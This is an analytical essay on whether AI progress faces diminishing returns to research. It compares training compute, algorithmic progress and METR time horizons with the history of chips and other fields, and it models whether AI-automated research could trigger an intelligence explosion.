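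The row for algorithms is the fairest comparison because it compares researchers with the results of research, as Bloom and colleagues do. Its figure of 1.9 is uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section imply values from 1.4 to 5.8, and counting the compute used for experiments would probably raise the figure. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms therefore seems to take a larger increase in research than doubling the transistors on a chip did, but probably a smaller one than doubling corn yields or the productivity of the whole economy.

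For training compute, the figures run from less than 2 to a million. Some of that range arises because the scaling laws compare models trained with the same methods, while the time horizon also rises when developers find better algorithms. Effective compute roughly corrects for this by including the gains from algorithms, but raises the time-horizon figure only from 1.7 to 2.5. Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of output.

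### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

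A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do half of all two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the time horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months, or three times a year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it grows about 1.7-fold (the cube root of 5) per doubling of the horizon. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold per doubling. These figures describe trends that occurred together, so they don't show that increasing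 compute 1.7-fold would double the horizon if nothing else changed.

A horizon can rise quickly because it depends on how often a model ruins a task, not on how well it predicts text. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. It will complete half of tasks about 6.6 hours long, so its horizon is 6.6 hours. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the horizon rises to 13.5 hours. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes roughly doubles the horizon, much as halving prediction error doubles Ord's measure of accuracy. But a model could halve its fatal mistakes while its average prediction error hardly changed.

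Time has a true zero, so doublings of the horizon have a definite meaning, unlike doublings of an exam score. But long horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. Even after it enlarged the collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or longer (METR 2026), so a few tasks had a large effect on the best models' scores. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

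These errors matter less for the table, which uses only the speed of doubling. Suppose the horizon seems to have doubled six times in two years, but the latest value is twice as high as it should be. The horizon has then doubled only five times, or once every 4.8 months instead of every 4, and each doubling goes with 1.9 times the compute instead of 1.7. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It did not test whether abler people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could also change the doubling time.

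The choice of years makes a bigger difference. METR's January analysis gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. If compute grows 5-fold a year, each doubling requires 2.4 times the compute, or 4.3 times the effective compute.

### Other tasks and other measures of progress

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. METR found similar exponential trends across these fields, so the compute behind each doubling may not differ much between them.

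Work inside AI companies may be a harder test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, uses data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

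Only the slower growth matters for the comparison with other technologies. If the horizon on real work doubled once a year, each doubling would accompany a 5-fold increase in compute, which is closer to the figure for the whole economy than to that for chips. But a few months of company data can't establish such a rate. Staff also choose what to give a model and may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

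*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Compute per doubling can't be calculated from a count of zero useful designs. A small improvement in the designs might not change that count, while a slightly larger one could produce several useful tests at once.

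The amount of compute behind each gain can also change. From August to October 2026, METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason. If compute grew at the same rate in both periods, a gain that used to accompany a fourfold increase in compute now accompanies a twofold increase.

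METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. AI's help is an input too, but a count of training compute leaves it out. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

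### An exam with a maximum score

A poor choice of output can make returns seem to diminish when they haven't. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes predictions that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. He argues that if this process had begun, each improvement would take less effort, but the effort is rising. His evidence includes a chart of spending on AI and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the exam fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. On these figures, the points gained per dollar fell about 20-fold.

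DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0 percent on the MMLU exam. A 16.1-point gain ending at that score would have started at 43.9 percent and removed 29 percent of the wrong answers. A 3.6-point gain from 88 percent would remove about the same share, 30 percent, even though it is less than a quarter as large in points. A model that starts at 88 percent cannot gain 16 points, because only 12 remain.

An imaginary model that halves its wrong answers every year shows how strong this effect can be.

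| Year | Wrong answers | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 |

If spending grows by half each year, the points gained per dollar fall 27-fold between year 1 and year 4. The maximum score accounts for an 8-fold fall, and the extra spending accounts for the rest. Judged only by points, progress would seem to have nearly stopped, even though counting mistakes would show no slowdown.

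The better way of counting depends on the purpose. A patient whose doctor relies on the model may care most about the number of mistakes that remain, and each halving removes fewer of them than the last. But a scale with a fixed limit can't show whether better models have become harder to build. In Naam's version of METR's chart, which covers roughly the same years, the 80 percent horizon rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

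Another problem is that El Louadi's spending figures cover far more than research that could raise an exam score. They come from firms that track investment, such as PitchBook and CB Insights. Dividing the gain on one old exam by the whole industry's spending is like dividing the growth in wheat yields by all spending on food. Developers also have less reason to work on an exam as their models approach full marks.

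His evidence does show that spending has risen steeply, and he says the rising cost of each improvement is consistent with conventional large-scale engineering. The history of older technologies supports him on that point. Chips improved about 3 million-fold over more than forty years, while the research needed for each doubling kept rising.

### Whether to expect steady progress from multiplying inputs

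Perhaps rising inputs need no special explanation in AI or anywhere else. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued this on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2018, after attending a conference about Bloom and colleagues' findings. He thinks constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, the pattern we expect unless we have evidence against it.

He supports this by imagining that growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers. The American economy grew about 2 percent a year in 1930, and the country now has about 25 times as many researchers, so growth would be 50 percent a year. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned around $50 million by 2018. Experimental psychology began with perhaps ten people and now has about 100,000, but nobody expects 10,000 times as many revolutionary insights from each generation.

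Other people at the conference suggested that only a few brilliant researchers matter, or that universities have become worse at supporting research. Alexander thinks easy discoveries come first. A German alchemist found phosphorus in 1669 by experimenting with urine. To find element 117, scientists had to ship a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, bombard it in a particle accelerator and search the data for atoms that lasted a few milliseconds. Bad university management can't explain his other example, marathon running, where records have improved no faster even though the world's population has grown 5-fold since 1900 and the number of marathons has risen from 2 to more than 800.

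In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar argument. He imagines a field with a limited number of possible discoveries, say 100, some much more important than others. The first researchers make the important and easy discoveries, and each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next.

Simple probability can produce the same pattern even if the supply of discoveries is unlimited. Suppose every research project is a random draw, and only a record, meaning a result that beats all earlier ones, counts as progress. The tenth project has a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 2.9 after 10 projects, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in projects adds about 2.3 records. If every record improves the technology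 by the same percentage, steady growth requires exponentially more projects.

Real researchers learn from earlier results, so they should do better than random draws. How much better varies by field, and Alexander's argument doesn't show how much. His imaginary 50 percent growth rate follows only if β is zero. Any β above zero rules it out, including the 0.2 for chips and the 7.2 for corn seed research. The argument gives good reason to expect rising inputs in AI, but it is consistent with both a technology that needs 15 percent more research for each doubling and one that needs 150 times as much.

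Some of Alexander's examples have the same defect as the exam. He counts an insight in psychology only if it deserves its own page in an introductory textbook. A textbook can't have 100,000 pages, so the count would level off even if psychologists kept making discoveries as good as the early ones. The human body similarly limits how fast anyone can run a marathon.

Falling research productivity isn't inevitable, either. Bloom and colleagues compared 1,712 American companies over two decades and found that research productivity, measured by sales growth, rose at 22 percent of them, though the sample excludes decades in which a company's sales shrank. Cotton is another exception when research is counted more broadly, as is cancer research before the mid-1980s.

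Several people at the conference asked whether it was fair to compare the percentage growth of transistors with the absolute number of researchers, since both have grown exponentially in absolute terms. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, replied that discoveries about transistors naturally produce percentage gains. A new material that fits 5 percent more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If each researcher made such discoveries at a constant rate, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth, so the need for 18 times as many is a real change.

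Webb's reasoning applies well to AI algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for training usually does so for both large and small training runs, although some methods work better at large scale. The reasoning doesn't apply to exam scores, because a discovery that adds ten points to a score of 50 percent can't add ten points to a score of 95 percent.

### How fast the inputs grow

AI is clearly unusual in how fast its inputs grow. At 5-fold a year, training compute doubles about every five months. Research effort doubled every ten years for chips, every nine for corn seeds and every sixteen for the whole economy. Training compute therefore doubles 20 to 40 times as fast, and grows as much in one year as chip research did in 24.

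The contrast is smaller but still large if we compare only people. AI research staff grows 2.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about 12 times as fast as research effort on chips did. The difference probably isn't only because AI is a young field growing from a small base. Intel's semiconductor research also started tiny, and its 347-fold growth averaged less than 15 percent a year.

Developers can expand compute quickly partly because they can buy chips that other people already know how to make. Training a new scientist takes many years, and a field that wants more scientists soon has to compete with other fields for the same people. Companies and investors can move money faster. Much of the growth in AI's inputs comes from their decisions to spend on AI instead of something else, which they can do only once with the same money.

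Such fast growth makes AI look much worse than chips when measured by how quickly research productivity falls over time. If we treat compute as research effort and the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, AI's research productivity halves every five months, compared with every ten years for chips. But the horizon doubles more than once in those five months. Measured by the decline in productivity per doubling, AI is much closer to chips than to corn.

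### Compute as part of production

Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips covers research but not the cost of running chip factories. A count of AI compute can mix research with production. An AI company uses some of its compute to test new ideas, which is research, and some to answer customers, which is production. A large training run falls between the two, because it applies methods that researchers have mostly worked out already to make a product that the company can copy at little cost.

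Production can grow enormously without anyone taking this as a sign of failure. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. In 1936 Wright described this pattern in the manufacture of aeroplanes. Workers get faster, managers remove wasted steps, and larger factories can use better machines. As a formula,

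cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × X^(−w)

where X is the total number made so far and w sets how fast the cost falls.

Solar panels are a well-known example. Their price has fallen by roughly 20 percent for each doubling of the total capacity that manufacturers have produced, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. At that rate, a $100 panel would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. Halving the price takes about 3.1 doublings, which means total production must grow 8.6-fold.

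Solar panels would look almost as bad as the whole economy in the first table, with 8.6 times the input for each halving of cost. Hardly anyone regards this as a burden, because the input consists of panels that customers pay for and that generate electricity for decades. Compute used to answer customers' questions is similar, since its growth mainly reflects demand for the product. A training run is harder to justify this way because nobody buys the run itself, and the company has to recover its cost from the resulting model before a better one replaces it.

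Scaling laws look much like Wright's law. With an exponent of 0.15, each doubling of training compute reduces the avoidable error by about 10 percent, while each doubling of cumulative solar production reduces the price by about 20 percent. Moore's law can also take this form. If the total number of transistors ever made doubles every year and their price falls 30 percent a year, the price falls 30 percent with each doubling of that total. The same figures would also fit if research alone lowered the price and lower prices led people to buy more. Telling these explanations apart requires data from periods when production grew at different speeds.

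AI differs from other technologies in what carries over from one year to the next. A solar factory benefits from all the panels made before, and chip designers start from the best existing chip. A constant number of researchers can therefore keep improving a technology, even if the percentage gains shrink. A large AI training run often starts from scratch, and repeating it with the same methods, data and compute produces a model about as good as the first. Developers sometimes continue training an existing model, so part of the earlier training carries over. When they don't, and training compute stops growing, all further improvement in the trained models has to come from better algorithms and data.

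## What decades of steady growth imply for AI

By 1981 the chip industry needed about twice as much research as in 1971 to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years. Transistor counts still doubled another 16 times by 2014, while research effort kept growing. So a rising need for research doesn't by itself show that AI, or any other technology, is about to stall.

The same history is much weaker evidence that AI will keep improving for decades. The case studies favour technologies with long records of progress, so we can't use them to estimate how often technologies keep improving. A technology that stalls early rarely has such a record. Airliners, for example, have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s, and they aren't among the case studies.

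Chips also kept improving only because companies kept paying for more research. The 18-fold increase in research that Bloom and colleagues found took 43 years, or about 7 percent a year. AI training compute, growing 5-fold a year, increases 18-fold in about 22 months. An industry that starts small can expand its research by 7 percent a year for a very long time before anyone asks whether the economy can afford it, but at AI's growth rate that question comes up within a few years.

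### How long spending can keep growing

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned spending on data centres and other long-lived assets is up 77 percent from the year before. The table extends the $725 billion at two growth rates. It assumes that American GDP is about $31 trillion in 2026 and grows 4.5 percent a year, not adjusted for inflation.

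| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of US GDP | Spending at 30% growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 33% | $2.7 trillion | 7% |

All private investment in the United States, including new houses, is less than a fifth of GDP. Four companies can't spend a third of GDP in 2031 unless AI has made the economy far larger by then. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, since the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things like warehouses. But even after any reasonable correction for this, spending couldn't grow 77 percent a year for another decade.

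Even that growth in spending wouldn't sustain the recent growth in training compute. With performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year, 77 percent more money buys about 2.6 times as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year, they must be using a larger share of the chips each year or running for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

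Local opposition, as well as money, limits data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That total is about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has slowed construction only slightly.

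The main reply is that AI could pay for its own expansion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. The chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would lead investors to put trillions of dollars into making more. At $20 an hour, 20 million such chips running day and night would bring in about $3.5 trillion a year, nearly enough to cover the 2029 figure in the faster scenario.

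The weak point in this argument is the price of the work. Knowledge work earns $20 an hour or more because people who can do it are scarce, and 20 million tireless AI substitutes would greatly increase the supply. Competition between AI companies could push the price of an hour's work towards the $2 it costs to supply. Customers would benefit greatly, but the companies would have less money for the next round of chips.

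AI companies still earn far less than they spend. Cunningham and colleagues put their revenue growth at around 3-fold a year, but say that outside investors finance most of their spending. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson says in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that revenue has plateaued far below the level that could justify current spending, which raises fears of a crash and deep cuts to AI development. Spending that depends on investors' expectations can grow faster than revenue for a while, but it can also fall much faster.

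### What slower inputs would do

If spending on AI eventually grows no faster than the economy, training compute would still grow, perhaps 1.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, because chips would keep delivering more computation per dollar. If algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. With logarithmic returns, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of that growth factor, so AI would improve at about 56 percent of its former pace (ln 4.5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.56).

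The table also shows what happens if algorithmic progress slows. The last column starts from a time horizon that doubles every four months and assumes that the horizon follows effective compute.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Pace of progress | Months for the time horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 100% | 4 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 56% | 7 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 30% | 13 |
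| 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 22% | 18 |
| 1.5-fold | none | 15% | 27 |

Progress would still be fast in the second row, where the horizon doubles every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019, a period when few people thought AI had stalled. Even in the last row, the horizon would double about four times in nine years.

Algorithms probably would slow down, though, because researchers need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff, compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1. If spending levels off, a company might stop adding staff while its compute for experiments grows 1.5-fold a year. If staff and compute matter equally, research effort then grows only about 1.2-fold a year, and algorithms eventually improve at the same rate (fourth row of the table).

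Algorithmic progress could slow quickly. Under the idea production function with λ and β both equal to 1, it falls from 3-fold a year to about 1.8-fold within a year of the change. With both at 0.4, which gives the same r, it falls only to about 2.3-fold.

Some algorithms also need large training runs to help much. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms stop helping once their efficiency exceeds the amount of training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Nobody knows how close real AI development is to this extreme. If it's at all close, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms during a spending slowdown without making AI much more capable.

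Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, mainly because the easy gains from moving compute into reinforcement learning will have run out. The decline could also be more gradual, if AI's share of the economy stops rising and compute then grows only through better chips. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, it would add about a quarter as much each year on a logarithmic scale. Progress would then be slow by recent standards, but it would not plateau.

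That fallback depends on chips continuing to improve, and spending on AI now pays for much of the research behind them. If that spending levelled off, chip research might level off too, though chip progress would slow only gradually because β is low for chips.

### When AI does the research

All these forecasts assume that people do the research. That was true in every earlier case, since a product like corn can't do research. Computers have helped engineers design chips for decades, but the engineers still had to be hired and trained. If AI systems could do AI research themselves, progress in AI would increase the research effort, which would lead to further progress.

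Something similar happened before the twentieth century. Ord's essay *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the economist Michael Kremer's work on population over the past million years, which found that population grew faster as it got larger. This fits a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Bloom and colleagues' evidence comes almost entirely from after that. The short post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* calls the recent slowdown in growth a historical aberration, because growth has sped up over the long run.

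The idea production function, in which the growth rate of A is α · S^λ · A^(−β), shows when a loop of this kind speeds up. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that AI supplies all the research effort S on a fixed amount of compute C. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same compute can run twice as many AI researchers, so S = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

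growth rate of A = α · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ ÷ β is above 1, the exponent on A is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. When r is above 1, doubling the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI, and with it the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time.

The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes, in months, if the first takes a year.

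| r | λ | β | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

In the third row, the doublings shorten so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into 41 months. Nobody expects this to literally happen, and Ord treats such a result as a sign that the model must stop applying before then. r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β, so the fourth row takes more than twice as long as the third to reach infinite doublings, even though r is the same.

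The history of chips is the most favourable precedent for an explosion, even though it seemed to show diminishing returns. Each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. If better chips had automatically led to proportionally more chip researchers, Moore's law would have sped up dramatically. But most estimates of r for AI algorithms are much lower, from 0.4 to about 2. However, a company can use a better algorithm on the machines it already has, whereas a better chip design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips.

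A positive exponent guarantees that the number of AI researchers will grow but not that they will become more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the practical question is how much each improvement in AI helps people produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the next doubling will take just as long only if research effort also doubles. To keep up that pace without more staff or chips, the 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

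They then estimate the actual gain. Their best comparison is between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50 percent, short of the 100 percent needed.

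Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if the engineers were right about their own work, research also takes compute, which doesn't become more productive when engineers do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If pay is a good guide to how much staff contribute, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent for each point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs.

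The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he says the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He points to the short time horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks. In Anthropic's data, its models help with or lead more than 90 percent of research tasks but complete none of them on their own.

These figures are good evidence against full automation today. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs regular correction can still save its user a lot of time.

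Averages over the past two years could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made no difference to engineers and the last 8 made them four times as productive. The recent gain would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been rising recently, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, so the company evidently thinks the help is worth paying for.

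### The acceleration at Anthropic

In September, a few weeks before METR published its study of Anthropic, Naam wrote that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included models that Anthropic hadn't released, so nobody outside the company could have seen the full acceleration in September.

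A doubling of the pace is serious evidence that AI now helps AI research, but it doesn't show that this feedback loop can sustain itself. Suppose each unit of progress in algorithms leads to another half a unit through better AI assistance. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the total approaches two units. A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually double the pace that growing staff and compute would have produced alone, and then stop accelerating. To distinguish this from a runaway loop, we would have to see whether progress keeps speeding up.

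Better algorithms alone can't easily explain the size of the acceleration. If Anthropic's compute still grows 5-fold a year and returns are logarithmic, algorithms would have to improve about 34-fold a year, instead of 3-fold, for progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Algorithms may be improving that quickly, but some of the gain may come from training aimed at the kinds of task in the index. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Hanson suggests a one-time jump as another possible explanation.

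Staff gave even higher estimates in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a speedup for one person can differ from the speedup for the whole company.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

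The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report as a warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, though he acknowledges that bottlenecks might appear. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas remain doubtful. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, summarises their finding that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, even as progress sped up, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

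Both sides could be right so far. When each unit of progress takes more research than the last, as it did for chips, β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ.

### Work that only people can do

Partial automation of research may never be enough to cause explosive growth. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing. The project still takes a week, so research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the other nine weeks of work. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a similar result from an economic model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, growth accelerates rapidly if machines take over invention completely, but stays steady if the remaining human work is important enough.

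In Tadepalli's model, the human share of the work can shrink without ever reaching zero. AI progress has to increase both the number of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, and how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. Both have to grow quickly enough, and neither can replace the other. He objects to simpler models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

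AI's capability limits how much it can raise research output. With Tadepalli's value for how easily one research task can substitute for another, even unlimited compute could raise output at most about 6-fold if AI can do half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent. Efficiency determines how close a company can get to that limit with the compute it has.

The two margins, capability and efficiency, each have their own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and only 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49 percent of cases led to an explosion. That share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

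The 49 percent is best read as meaning that we don't know, because the efficiency estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. The capability estimate seems to meet its condition more comfortably, but it depends on METR's time horizons, and horizons on real research work may be growing more slowly. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, and that need could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

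That omission could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. If AI researchers think of ideas 50 times as fast but the company can test only twice as many, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. More ideas alone wouldn't help, but better judgment about which ones to test would, and so would tests that use less compute.

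The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in the Noahpinion essay, makes the opposite case. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that persistence and ideas borrowed from neighbouring subjects help researchers in both fields, and that computers can check the results in both. An automated researcher that works 10 times as fast as a person and never sleeps would do roughly 50 times as much each week.

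The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research with a quick and cheap test, such as making existing software run faster. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can judge only after a large training run. A computer can check a proof quickly, but testing a new design for a frontier model can take months and a great deal of money.

AI may also exhaust the possible improvements in the work it does best. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed, which AI can at most double. Or suppose training has two stages that each account for half the cost. If AI makes the first stage free, total cost falls by half but can't fall further until someone improves the second. Progress in such cases comes in a short burst that could look just like the start of explosive growth.

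Running more copies of a model may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents. More agents finish many separate problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may disappear. This corresponds to a low λ in the idea production function. A low λ would hold back an intelligence explosion more than it held back the chip industry, because a fixed stock of compute supplies more research mainly by running more copies. Naam says the experimental data are still thin.

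Even with an r well above 1, it takes time to build a better system and put it to work on the next one. Ord calls this the generation time. In the third row of the table of doublings, the fifth doubling takes three months and the tenth about 16 days. If a company needs three months to train and test a new model, progress can still be faster than exponential, provided each generation improves on the last by a larger factor. But it can't rise towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time also shrinks towards zero. Ord expects the fastest period of progress to end when companies can no longer shorten the generation time.
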